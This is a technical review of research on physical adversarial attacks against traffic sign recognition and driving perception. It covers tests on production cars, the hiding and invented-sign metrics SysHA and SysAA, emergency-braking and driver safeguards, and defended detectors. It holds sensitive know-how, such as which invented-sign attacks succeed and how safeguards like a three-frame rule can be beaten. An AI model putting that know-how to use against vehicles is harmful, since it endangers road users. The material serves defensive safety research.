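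In *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Wang, Luo and colleagues planned tests on a research chassis the size of a real car. The 2023 paper reports driving results only from simulation and leaves tests on real vehicles to future work. LG stopped developing the SVL simulator in January 2022. By 2025, the group's test software ran on CARLA, where researchers used it to count unnecessary stops at false stop signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

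The SysAdv signs were also designed with full access to the detectors they attacked, which someone targeting a production car would normally lack. The simulated car relied on a tracker that can drop a sign before the car reaches it. Most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

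## Traffic signs in commercial cars, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested four production cars against three published attacks meant to hide traffic signs, and the attacks nearly always failed. The cars' memory for signs may be one reason. That memory should also make it easier to get a car to detect a sign that does not exist, and in 2025 another team did this with two production cars.

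### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues tested four of five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limit signs, and car 2 recognises both, so there were five sign functions to attack.

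Wang and colleagues used RP2, SIB and FTE, the only sign-hiding attacks that had also fooled detectors other than the ones they were designed for. They tuned the patterns on two substitute detectors (surrogate models), YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five sign functions gave 30 combinations.

Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, starting about 50 m away on a sunny afternoon. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. With ordinary signs, every car displayed the right sign in every run.

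In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. The other two, RP2 tuned on Faster R-CNN and SIB tuned on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from car 2 every time. RP2 tuned on YOLO v5 and SIB tuned on Faster R-CNN never worked on car 2. No attack hid the speed limit sign from any car. FTE, which had kept a speed limit off a production car's display in 2022, failed on all four cars.

The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers against detectors they were not tuned for. The older figure is mostly a share of frames, while the newer one is a share of drives past a sign, and reading the sign correctly in a few frames of a drive may be enough to defeat the attack. The rate would therefore have dropped sharply even if the cars' detectors were no better than the research models.

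Three runs per combination is also very few. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because all three runs always agreed. But three failures are compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time, and three successes with one that works only 37% of the time. The evidence is stronger for speed limit signs, where the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 5.4% if the 54 runs with an attacked sign count as independent trials of a single attack. But those runs used only six printed patterns and three cars. Testing 14 signs three times each already took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a much longer session.

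Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by the five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assume that each brand uses the same system in all its models. The true share is probably much lower.

### A sign remembered for a minute

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars store a sign. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. If the car still had the sign stored, it would display a speed limit on reaching that spot, or keep displaying a stop sign until that spot and then remove it.

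Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a minute, whereas Car 1 had always lost it after 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's type and position and clears them only when it has passed that position. In the 2023 simulations, the most persistent tracker kept a sign for only two seconds after it was last detected.

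The cars displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply. If a car showed a higher limit as soon as it detected the sign, a driver who followed the display would be speeding until they reached the sign.

In the 2023 simulations, a hiding attack could also work by making the tracker drop a sign it had already confirmed. Spatial memorisation prevents this, so the attack has to keep the car from storing the sign for the whole approach.

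The memory does not explain the differences between the cars:

| Sign function | Still remembered after 60 s | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

The attacks succeeded against only one sign function, which had the memory, and all of them failed against the only car without it. In the six successful runs, car 2 approached the stop sign for about 22 seconds and never detected it well enough to display it, so its detector must have been weak against these two patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model because new designs take years to reach production cars.

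### Two measures that include the memory

Few researchers can borrow or rent several production cars, so Wang and colleagues also devised a way to estimate what such a car would display from a film of the sign. Suppose the detector normally finds the sign from a distance d. The researchers divide this distance into n equal bands and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each band, f₁ to fₙ. If a car travelling at speed v needs a time t to store a sign, it covers a stretch of v·t while doing so. Each band then contains k of these stretches:

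k = d/(n·v·t)

A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, so the probabilities multiply:

SysHA = f₁^k · f₂^k · … · fₙ^k

An appearing attack has to work in only one stretch, so it fails only if it fails in all of them:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k · (1 − f₂)^k · … · (1 − fₙ)^k

Suppose an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, so its average success rate is 50%. As a hiding attack, it always fails because the car stores the sign in the near half, so SysHA is 0%. The same attack always succeeds at making a sign appear, so SysAA is 100%.

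With equal success rates in each band, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. Wang and colleagues prove this by listing the possible outcomes. SysAA is the total probability of all outcomes with at least one success, and SysHA is the probability of the single outcome with success everywhere. Their proof is exact only when each band contains one stretch (k = 1), because otherwise f^k and (1 − f)^k do not add up to 1.

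A different argument covers the other cases. Let F be the average of the success rates and m = n·k the number of stretches in the whole approach. The n-th root of a product of n numbers is never larger than their average, so

SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n) ≤ F^m ≤ F

The last step requires m to be at least 1, which means that the sign is in view for long enough to store. The same reasoning applied to the failure rates gives 1 − SysAA ≤ (1 − F)^m ≤ 1 − F. Together:

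SysHA ≤ F ≤ SysAA

By these measures, the average success rate can only overstate the success of a hiding attack and understate that of an appearing one. For example, if both attacks work in half of the frames in each of the five stretches of an approach, the average success rate is 50% for both, but SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%.

### RP2 band by band

Wang and colleagues printed RP2's hiding attack on a stop sign and filmed it from 30 m, using YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and a storage time of one second, each 5 m band contains k = 30/(6 · 11.2 · 1), or 0.447 stretches:

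| Distance | Success rate f | f^k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 41.8% | 0.677 |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 0.357 |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 0.526 |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 0.827 |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 1.000 |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 1.000 |

The average success rate is 56.8%, but SysHA, the product of the last column, is only 10.5%. If the car needs half a second to store a sign, k doubles and SysHA falls to 1.1%.

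The two farthest bands make the average misleading. In the same group's 2023 footage, YOLO v2 never detected even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 m, so the attack probably didn't cause the misses there. Those bands raise the average from 35% to 57%, but they barely change SysHA because they multiply it by about 1.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the storage time. The memory test shows only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and 20 storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, which gave 6.6% for RP2. Averaging the formula directly gives about 5%. The difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues used the mean of the two success rates when a stretch spanned two bands.

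They also calculated SysHA for the other attacks, first on the detector each was designed for and then on six other detectors:

| Attack | Average, own detector | SysHA | Average, other detectors | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on the other detectors than on their own, although their average success rates on those detectors are lower. This is probably because the researchers averaged SysHA over the six detectors, and a single detector that misses the sign at every distance can raise that average considerably.

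SysHA averages 12.6% on the other detectors. Wang and colleagues see its similarity to the 6.67% from the real cars as a sign that memory is a major cause of the failures, but the comparison is weak because the cars drove at only 5 mph. With a storage time of one second, an attack that hides the sign in 40% of frames at every distance from 30 m has a SysHA of 13% at 30 mph, but less than one in 100,000 at 5 mph. For an attack that works in 90% of frames, SysHA is 79% at 30 mph and 24% at 5 mph. Driving slowly made the test safe but gave the cars far more chances to detect each sign than they would have on a street, so some of the attacks that failed on the roof might succeed at normal speed.

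### What the measures assume

The formulas treat the stretches as independent, as the 2023 simulation did with frames. If an attack succeeds at every distance on half of all days and fails at every distance on the others, its average success rate is 50% and it hides the sign on 50% of approaches, but SysHA with five stretches would give 3.1%. The independence assumption affects the size of the gaps between the three quantities but not their order, because an attack can never work at every distance more often than it works on average, or at one or more distances less often than it works on average.

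The measures also use the share of frames in which an attack works as the probability that it works for a whole stretch. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the car stores signs. Suppose a stretch lasts one second, or 20 frames, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of them at random. Under SysHA, the probability that the attack works for the whole stretch is then 90%. The actual probability is 12% if the car stores a sign after detecting it in a single frame, and 99.8% if it must detect the sign in four frames in a row.

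A third kind of attack changes the value on a sign instead of hiding a sign or inventing one. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they note that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. In the 2022 tests of FTE, one altered 40 km/h sign was nearly always read as 60 from 20 to 25 m away, but much less often within 10 m. A car would probably store 60 if it keeps its first reading and 40 if it keeps its last.

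### The advantage of invented signs

The SIB team designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, so the two are easy to compare:

| SIB attack | Average success rate | Estimated effect on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, own detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, own detector | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |

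Hiding a sign looks easier than inventing one when success is counted by frames, but inventing one is much easier when success is judged by what a car with spatial memorisation would display. By the second measure, called SysAA for invented signs, refining the attack has little value. One published improvement raised the average success rate of an invented stop sign from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

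Another reason invented limits matter more than hidden ones for speed control is that they can take any value the software accepts, while a missed sign only leaves the previous limit in force. If cruise control in a car travelling at 50 km/h adopted a false limit of 5 km/h and braked at 3.5 m/s², the car would slow to that limit in 3.6 seconds and 27 m.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2021) tested an add-on camera that displays speed limits and warnings to the driver. The camera accepted a false sign after it had been projected for only 100 milliseconds, or two frames at 20 frames a second. On a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, it displayed a limit of 90 km/h.

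The same experiment suggests a weakness in Thatcham's proposal to filter out limits that a country does not use. The researchers projected 21 unusual values, and the camera ignored 15 of them. But it displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A filter that checks only the final reading would accept these misreadings in countries that use those limits.

Manufacturers can make invented signs less effective by requiring a longer look before the car stores a sign, but this makes real signs easier to hide. Suppose a car approaches at 30 mph and its detector works from 30 m. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, raising the storage time from 0.2 seconds to one second has these effects:

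| Attack | Stored after 0.2 s | Stored after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sign, detected in 30% of frames | 98% success | 55% success |
| Real sign, hidden in 90% of frames | 31% success | 79% success |

The memory also means that a defended detector has to spot a hidden sign only once on the approach, but has to reject a fake one every time.

### Invented signs on two production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test of invented signs against two cars from leading brands. The attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but register as signs in a detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. A driver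 who sees the display change may therefore not know why.

The researchers tested a false 5 km/h limit and a false warning of children crossing, placed either in front of the car or to one side. They drove past ten times in each scenario and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. A passenger in the back seat watched the display, which showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This agrees with the prediction that inventing a sign is easier than hiding one, but it does not show that memory is the cause, because DiffSign is also a stronger attack on single frames. In outdoor footage, its false speed limit fooled a detector in 97% to 99% of frames, depending on the light, so the attack would succeed with or without a memory. A weaker attack would be a better test, such as DiffSign's false stop sign at night, which worked in only 47.8% of frames. The researchers expect spatial memorisation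 to raise this to 100%, but they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

Both studies used signs that were not on any map. Wang and colleagues put theirs up temporarily on a roof, so map data could not have helped the cars resist the hiding attacks. A car that checks the signs its camera reads against a map might reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

### From the display to the brakes

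Neither study measured the car's speed. A sign shown on the display may not reach the cruise control, and the software may check it again first. In older tests, some cars did act on such readings. In McAfee's 2020 test, the cruise control adopted the misread limit. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The team reported in its summary that the sign was visible for 125 milliseconds, but gave 500 in another account.

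For a real stop sign, a correct display can also come too late. At 30 mph and a storage time of one second, RP2's success rates imply that the car would miss the sign completely on about 15% of approaches. On about another 70%, it would display the sign but still cross the line, because it needs 15 m to stop and would not have stored the sign by then. SysHA counts these late displays as failures of the attack. The patch may not be the cause of the delay, since YOLO v2 missed an ordinary stop sign about as often as the patched one at 15 to 20 m in the 2023 footage.

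Timing also matters for false stop signs. The DiffSign researchers tested their attack and three patterns from earlier methods, including SIB's appearing attack, ten times each in CARLA. The car stopped for DiffSign in every run and never for the others. In filmed tests, YOLO v3 recognised SIB's false sign only from about 15 m, but DiffSign's from 30 m. SIB has a SysAA of 87.6% on YOLO v3, so a car with spatial memorisation would probably have displayed the false stop sign, but in the simulation the detection came too late to make the car brake.

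## Controllers, emergency brakes and drivers that override perception, from 2025

After a wrong reading reaches the controller, the software may still limit the command, automatic emergency braking (AEB) may override it, or the driver may step in. Most attack tests before 2025 left out some or all of these safeguards. When researchers added them, the same AEB system prevented every accident in one set of runs and fewer than a fifth in another, depending on where it got its distance data.

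### When emergency braking starts

AEB commonly relies on the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed). In the version that Chen and colleagues built for their OpenPilot tests, the car first warns the driver when

time to collision < 2.5 s + v/a

where v is the car's speed, a is the driver's assumed braking rate and 2.5 seconds is the assumed reaction time. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes in three stages. The last column shows where each stage would start for a car at 50 mph closing on one at 30 mph:

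| Time to collision below | Braking | Distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| v/3.8 | 90% | 53 m |
| v/5.8 | 95% | 34 m |
| v/9.8 | 100% | 20 m |

These thresholds make the car brake early. If the obstacle is stationary, a time to collision of v/3.8 means a distance of v²/3.8, from which the car could stop by braking at 1.9 m/s². The simpler AEB in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* brakes when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. At 50 mph, Chen and colleagues' AEB starts braking at 5.9 seconds.

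Braking earlier prevents more collisions but also causes more needless braking. When another car cut in during normal driving, the time to collision fell to 2.3 seconds. At any speed above 20 mph, this AEB would have braked hard at that point, although 19 of the 20 runs ended without an accident. Chen and colleagues give no figures for needless braking.

### True and false distances

Chen and colleagues had OpenPilot drive at 50 mph towards slower traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. In their six scenarios, the car ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down or stopped suddenly, another car cut in, or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes. They used fault injection to reproduce the errors that printed patches had caused in earlier studies. They added 10 m to the estimated distance when the true distance was below 80 m, 15 m when it was below 25 m, and 38 m when it was below 20 m. Other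 faults changed the curvature of the path the car tries to follow, and mixed faults changed both distance and curvature.

Two starting distances and ten repetitions brought the total to 360 runs for each combination of safety layers, or 120 for each type of fault. Without safety layers, the car crashed or left its lane in every run. The table shows the share of these accidents that the layers prevented. "Limits" are the caps on acceleration and braking in OpenPilot's firmware.

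| Active layers | Distance faults | Curvature faults | Mixed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with the false distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits, AEB with the false distance | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits, AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

For distance faults, AEB's performance depended on which sensor it used. An AEB that receives the false value still gets 38 m as the distance when the bumpers touch. With that value, behind a car doing 30 mph, its first braking stage would start only if the following car were doing at least 46 mph. Curvature faults leave the distance correct, so both versions of AEB did about equally well. In some cases the car was also speeding towards the one ahead, and AEB stopped it before it left the lane.

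An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gave a less reassuring result for independent sensors. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the camera images inside the car. Barely visible changes made OpenPilot overestimate the distance to the car ahead. Without safety layers, all 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. The driver, the command limits and an AEB with its own unaltered camera images together prevented 51.3% of these collisions. When AEB used the same altered images as OpenPilot, the layers prevented 17.4%, the same as with AEB switched off.

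AEB with its own camera activated in every run, but often too late, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to how gradually the attack changed the car's movement. Their car also drove faster than Chen and colleagues' (60 mph), with older software and in a different simulator, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap between 51.3% and 100%. The timing of the attack probably matters too, because Zhou and colleagues started the image changes at the most dangerous moments, and the same changes at random moments caused a collision in only 3.5% of runs without safety layers.

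The AEB had prevented every collision in 500 conventional test runs based on the United Nations procedure for emergency braking. In those runs, perception was intact and the car never exceeded 58 km/h, whereas the attack runs began at 97 km/h.

To separate the effect of the false image from that of the bad commands it produced, Zhou and colleagues also recorded the car's acceleration commands under attack and replayed them in runs with unaltered images. The safety layers, including an automatic emergency brake that used the same camera as the cruise control, prevented 65.5% of collisions in these runs, compared with 17.4% under the original attack. Injecting faults into the commands alone would therefore greatly overestimate the protection, because a real perception error can also disable the emergency brake.

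A distance estimate that includes radar can still depend on the camera. OpenPilot takes a weighted average of the radar and camera distances. If the radar measures 20 m, the camera gives 36 m and both have equal weight, the result is 28 m. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, averaging reduced the error but did not prevent the collisions.

They also tested a 2020 Lexus with OpenPilot, using a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car on its back. The Lexus approached from 50 m away with a set speed of 28 mph. It followed the dummy safely when the images were unaltered but hit it when they were altered, even though automatic emergency braking activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact.

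### Safety layers that get in each other's way

For mixed faults, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but only 50% to 52% when AEB and command limits were also active. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AEB overriding the driver in their simulation. Many of these accidents were lane departures, which a driver can prevent by steering.

The paper's own results do not support this explanation. With the driver and the command limits but no AEB, the rate was 38%. The rate therefore fell when the limits were added and rose again when AEB was added. Most of the additional accidents were lane departures, which occurred in 54% of runs with the limits and 23% without them. Perhaps the limits also restricted the driver's steering, but the limits made little difference when only the curvature was false. The 120 runs cover only 12 situations, so a changed outcome in a few of them would shift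 the percentage considerably.

Even if AEB caused some of the accidents, a real car might behave differently. Its driver can normally keep steering while AEB brakes, and can override false braking with the accelerator. The simulated order of priority does not allow this override.

Researchers could settle such questions by recording which command the car carried out at each moment. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a test system that does this for cars exchanging radio messages. It traces each false message to the speed command it produced and then to the vehicle's movement. The paper warns that a lower collision count is not evidence of improved safety, because the count does not show which vehicles acted on false information.

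A safety layer can also replace one kind of accident with another. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to take over the pedals and steering when OpenPilot's commands looked wrong, and gave it correct sensor data. Under distance faults, the network prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car had a lane or side accident in 66% of runs. Overall, it prevented 32.5% of accidents, fewer than the simulated driver did.

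OpenPilot also had 12 accidents in 120 runs without any injected fault. Ten of them happened in the 20 runs in which the car ahead stopped suddenly. Chen and colleagues trace these mainly to hard braking on a bend, where the car was still going too fast to stop. Ten runs began from each starting distance, so all ten accidents may have come from the distance that put the cars on the bend. Without the fault-free runs, accidents that would have happened anyway would have been attributed to the faults.

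### Correcting the direction but not the speed

In CARLA, Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving programs from a public competition. They placed patterns on the road meant to make the car either stop or steer the wrong way. The stopping patterns worked on all three.

Steering attacks on TCP and NEAT failed at first, although they changed the networks' output. Both networks predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a PID controller turns these into steering commands. If the points lead too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the car steer towards the target instead. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. The rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

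NEAT kept to its lane even without the rule, probably because of its controller. But the controller did not keep the car in its lane when the researchers switched off the rule and replaced the network's output with a constant false direction.

The difference between stopping and steering probably comes from the information the later software has. GPS targets show where the car should go, so a rule can use them to reject a false direction, but they do not show how fast the car should go or whether it has a reason to stop.

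The success of the stopping attacks also depended on the simulated light. Patterns failed if they did not account for the way CARLA's daylight washed out their colours. Wong and colleagues eventually switched off the lighting effects on the patterns, so the colours stayed almost the same in sun and shade. The colours of a printed pattern would vary more, so the attacks may be less effective on a real road.

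### Independent information about speed limits

AEB and command limits do little about a misread speed limit. AEB responds to obstacles, so it won't slow a car driving through a village at 80 km/h on an empty road. OpenPilot's command limits still let a car accelerate from 50 to 80 km/h in about four seconds. To reject the misread speed limit, the car needs another source, such as a map or an attentive driver.

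Several designs from 2026 add a second opinion, but not always from a separate source:

- *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) has a second perception system without AI. It recognises vehicles and pedestrians by fitting simple shapes such as rectangles and cylinders. This could provide independent data for emergency braking, but a system that fits shapes cannot read the number on a sign.
- *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) checks a neural network's driving commands against explicit traffic rules. The rules get their description of the scene from the same network. If the network misses a stop sign, the rule for stop signs may never apply.
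- *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) starts from the traditional practice of keeping machine-learning outputs out of the safety layer because nobody can verify them. It sets out conditions under which the safety layer can use such an output, in this case lane detection, and still keep its formal guarantees.

Data from other vehicles can be false even when it is separate from the car's own sensor data. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a car with adaptive cruise control combined its own sensor data with data from an attacking car. To avoid detection, the attacker kept each false position within half a metre of the true one. In CARLA, falsely placing a vehicle from the next lane in the car's own lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. Falsely placing a stopped vehicle outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and the time to collision fell from 2.6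 seconds to less than 1.5.

### Waiting before braking

Emergency brakes can also make a brief perception error worse. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In most of these cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When a real car ahead disappeared from the lidar data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late.

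The researchers then added three safeguards to the controller without changing the perception software:

| Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Brake hard only for obstacles present in three frames in a row | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly braking can change | Repeated braking and accelerating disappeared in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Collisions after a missed car fell from 27.3% to 9.4% |

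Slowing down made journeys 6.8% longer. The paper does not measure how much the other two safeguards delay braking for a real hazard, but the effect can be roughly estimated. If the lidar scans ten times a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. An AEB that starts 1.2 seconds before a collision and immediately brakes at 6.0 m/s² can stop for a stationary obstacle from speeds of up to 52 km/h. A delay of 0.2 seconds lowers that maximum to 43 km/h.

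The three-frame rule adds no delay if the lidar has already tracked the obstacle for a while. It does add delay when a car cuts in at close range, or when a hidden car reappears, which is the case that caused the collisions. An attacker can also get past the rule by keeping a false obstacle in place for three frames.

Limiting how quickly braking can change similarly lengthens the stopping distance. If braking can increase by at most 10 m/s² each second, the car takes 0.6 seconds to reach 6.0 m/s². It then stops in about the same distance as if it had braked at the full 6.0 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay.

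With all three safeguards, collisions fell by 68.9% and false emergency stops by 54.1%. These exact percentages may not be reliable, because the researchers inserted typical errors directly into the perception output instead of attacking a lidar. Some of the results without inserted errors also conflict. AEB should brake only when the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds, yet it braked in 6.1% of runs in which that time never fell below 1.6 seconds.

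### Simulated and real drivers

The simulated drivers in both OpenPilot studies notice a warning or unusual movement immediately, wait exactly 2.5 seconds and then respond correctly. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with other reaction times. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of accidents from curvature faults, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. For distance faults, the figures were 53% and 42%. A quick reaction probably helped less with distance faults because the simulated driver never had a reason to brake in many of the runs. With the standard 2.5-second reaction time, the driver braked in only 66% of distance-fault runs.

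An average takeover time of 2.5 seconds is plausible. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took over from an automated system. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers typically took much longer than the rest.

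A fixed reaction time leaves out this variation. Suppose half of all drivers react in 1.5 seconds and the other half in 3.5, which also averages 2.5. Half of them will react in time whether a warning leaves them two seconds or three, but a simulation that uses the fixed average predicts that none will with two seconds and all will with three.

The cases that Liang and colleagues review also begin with a request to take over, but a driver supervising a Level 2 system may not get one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 accident in which a car with Level 2 assistance hit a construction vehicle on an urban expressway without giving any warning.

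Reaction times also depend on the situation. In a steering experiment, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers responded more slowly and less consistently when the failure was less critical. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began responding to hazards later with hands-off assistance than when driving themselves, leaving them less time before a collision.

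Some drivers do not respond in time even when looking at the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and 21 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it, some without ever putting their hands on the wheel.

Whether a simulated driver notices an attack can depend on the threshold the researchers assume. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without automatic emergency braking, the driver intervened if the image on the car's screen changed by more than 15%, and 82.6% of attacks caused a collision. With a threshold of 1%, 20.4% did, and with 0.5%, none did. The higher threshold seems more realistic, because when Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people videos of the altered images, nobody said they would take over while watching the two subtlest versions.

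The simulated driver's response may be even less realistic than the reaction time. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a driver who notices needless hard braking by the cruise control releases the brake after 2.5 seconds and presses the accelerator. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tested how real people respond to false emergency braking in a driving simulator. The car was travelling on a country road at a set speed of 100 km/h, with a truck behind it, when AEB began to brake at 5 m/s², enough to stop the car in 5.6 seconds. Pressing the accelerator would have cancelled the braking, as the researchers had explained to half of the 32 participants beforehand, but only seven managed to do it.

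## Defended detectors tested in the driving loop, 2025 and 2026

Emergency brakes and drivers act only after a wrong reading has reached the controls, and an emergency brake does not react to a stop line. Another approach is to defend the detector so that it finds the sign despite the patch. Most studies of such defences report how many frames or pictures the detector gets right. But a car must also detect the sign early enough to brake, and the defence takes computing time. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore tested defences in real or simulated moving vehicles.

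### Four kinds of defence

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. It needs no extra processing time on the road, but works best against attacks that resemble those in training. Image cleaning compresses, smooths or cuts out suspicious areas before the image reaches the detector. An ensemble combines several different detectors, so an attack pattern tuned to fool one may fail against the others.

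Some defenses check detections over time for events that real objects rarely cause, such as a sign vanishing midway through an approach. *FlyTrap* (2025) lists several, including PercepGuard, which examines the shape and movement of an object's bounding box, and VisionGuard, which relies on the car's own motion. A sign hidden for the whole approach might escape a check on the car's motion, because the car would keep its speed.

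Wu and colleagues compared adversarial training and image cleaning with their own defence, an ensemble called AdROD, on still images with digitally added patches. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or drew the box in the wrong place. The stop-sign patch was SysAdv, the 2023 design tuned to a car's stopping distance.

| Defence | Attack success, stop sign | Attack success, car | Time per image |
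|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 91.3% | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 61.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing of sharp textures (LGS) | 52.1% | 64.8% | 1.1 |
| Removal of patch-like areas (SAC) | 72.8% | 64.4% | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 89.5% | 6.7 |
| AdROD, continuous mode | 19.5% | 24.7% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD on the stop sign, which the training had covered, but much worse on cars. AdROD protected both but took 13 times as long as the plain detector.

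### Detectors generated from random noise

AdROD starts from an ordinary YOLO detector. A second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns random numbers into small adjustments to the detector's weights, so each set of numbers produces a slightly different detector. The software also uses these numbers to shuffle the pixels within small blocks of the image before that detector receives it. Training uses only ordinary images. Since AdROD can generate new detectors for every frame, an attacker cannot know in advance which ones a patch will have to fool.

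The defense needs both varied weights and shuffling. In a separate test, SysAdv succeeded in 70.5% of images with neither, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

In the continuous mode, ten generated detectors examine every frame. Accepting every detection from all ten would recover many hidden signs but also add false detections, and it lowered a standard accuracy score on ordinary images from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD therefore accepts confident detections and, among the weak ones, only the ten on which the detectors disagree most. A patch tends to fool only some of the detectors, whereas all of them respond similarly to ordinary false detections. Combining this selection with the plain detector's results raised the score to 0.541.

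In AdROD's on-demand mode, the plain detector runs alone while a Kalman tracker follows each object. Objects normally shrink or move out of the picture before they disappear. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object near its predicted position.

On the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer, the plain detector processed 66.9 frames a second and the continuous mode processed 5.4. The on-demand mode ran at about the plain detector's speed when idle and averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack. If none of the ten detectors finds the missing object, the on-demand mode takes as long as the continuous mode.

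An attacker could exploit this difference. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that methods whose computation varies with the input can lose their efficiency when someone chooses inputs that require more of it. An object that repeatedly appears and vanishes might have this effect on AdROD. The on-demand mode limits the damage by switching off the extra detectors after they have recovered nothing for a sustained period, but Wu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

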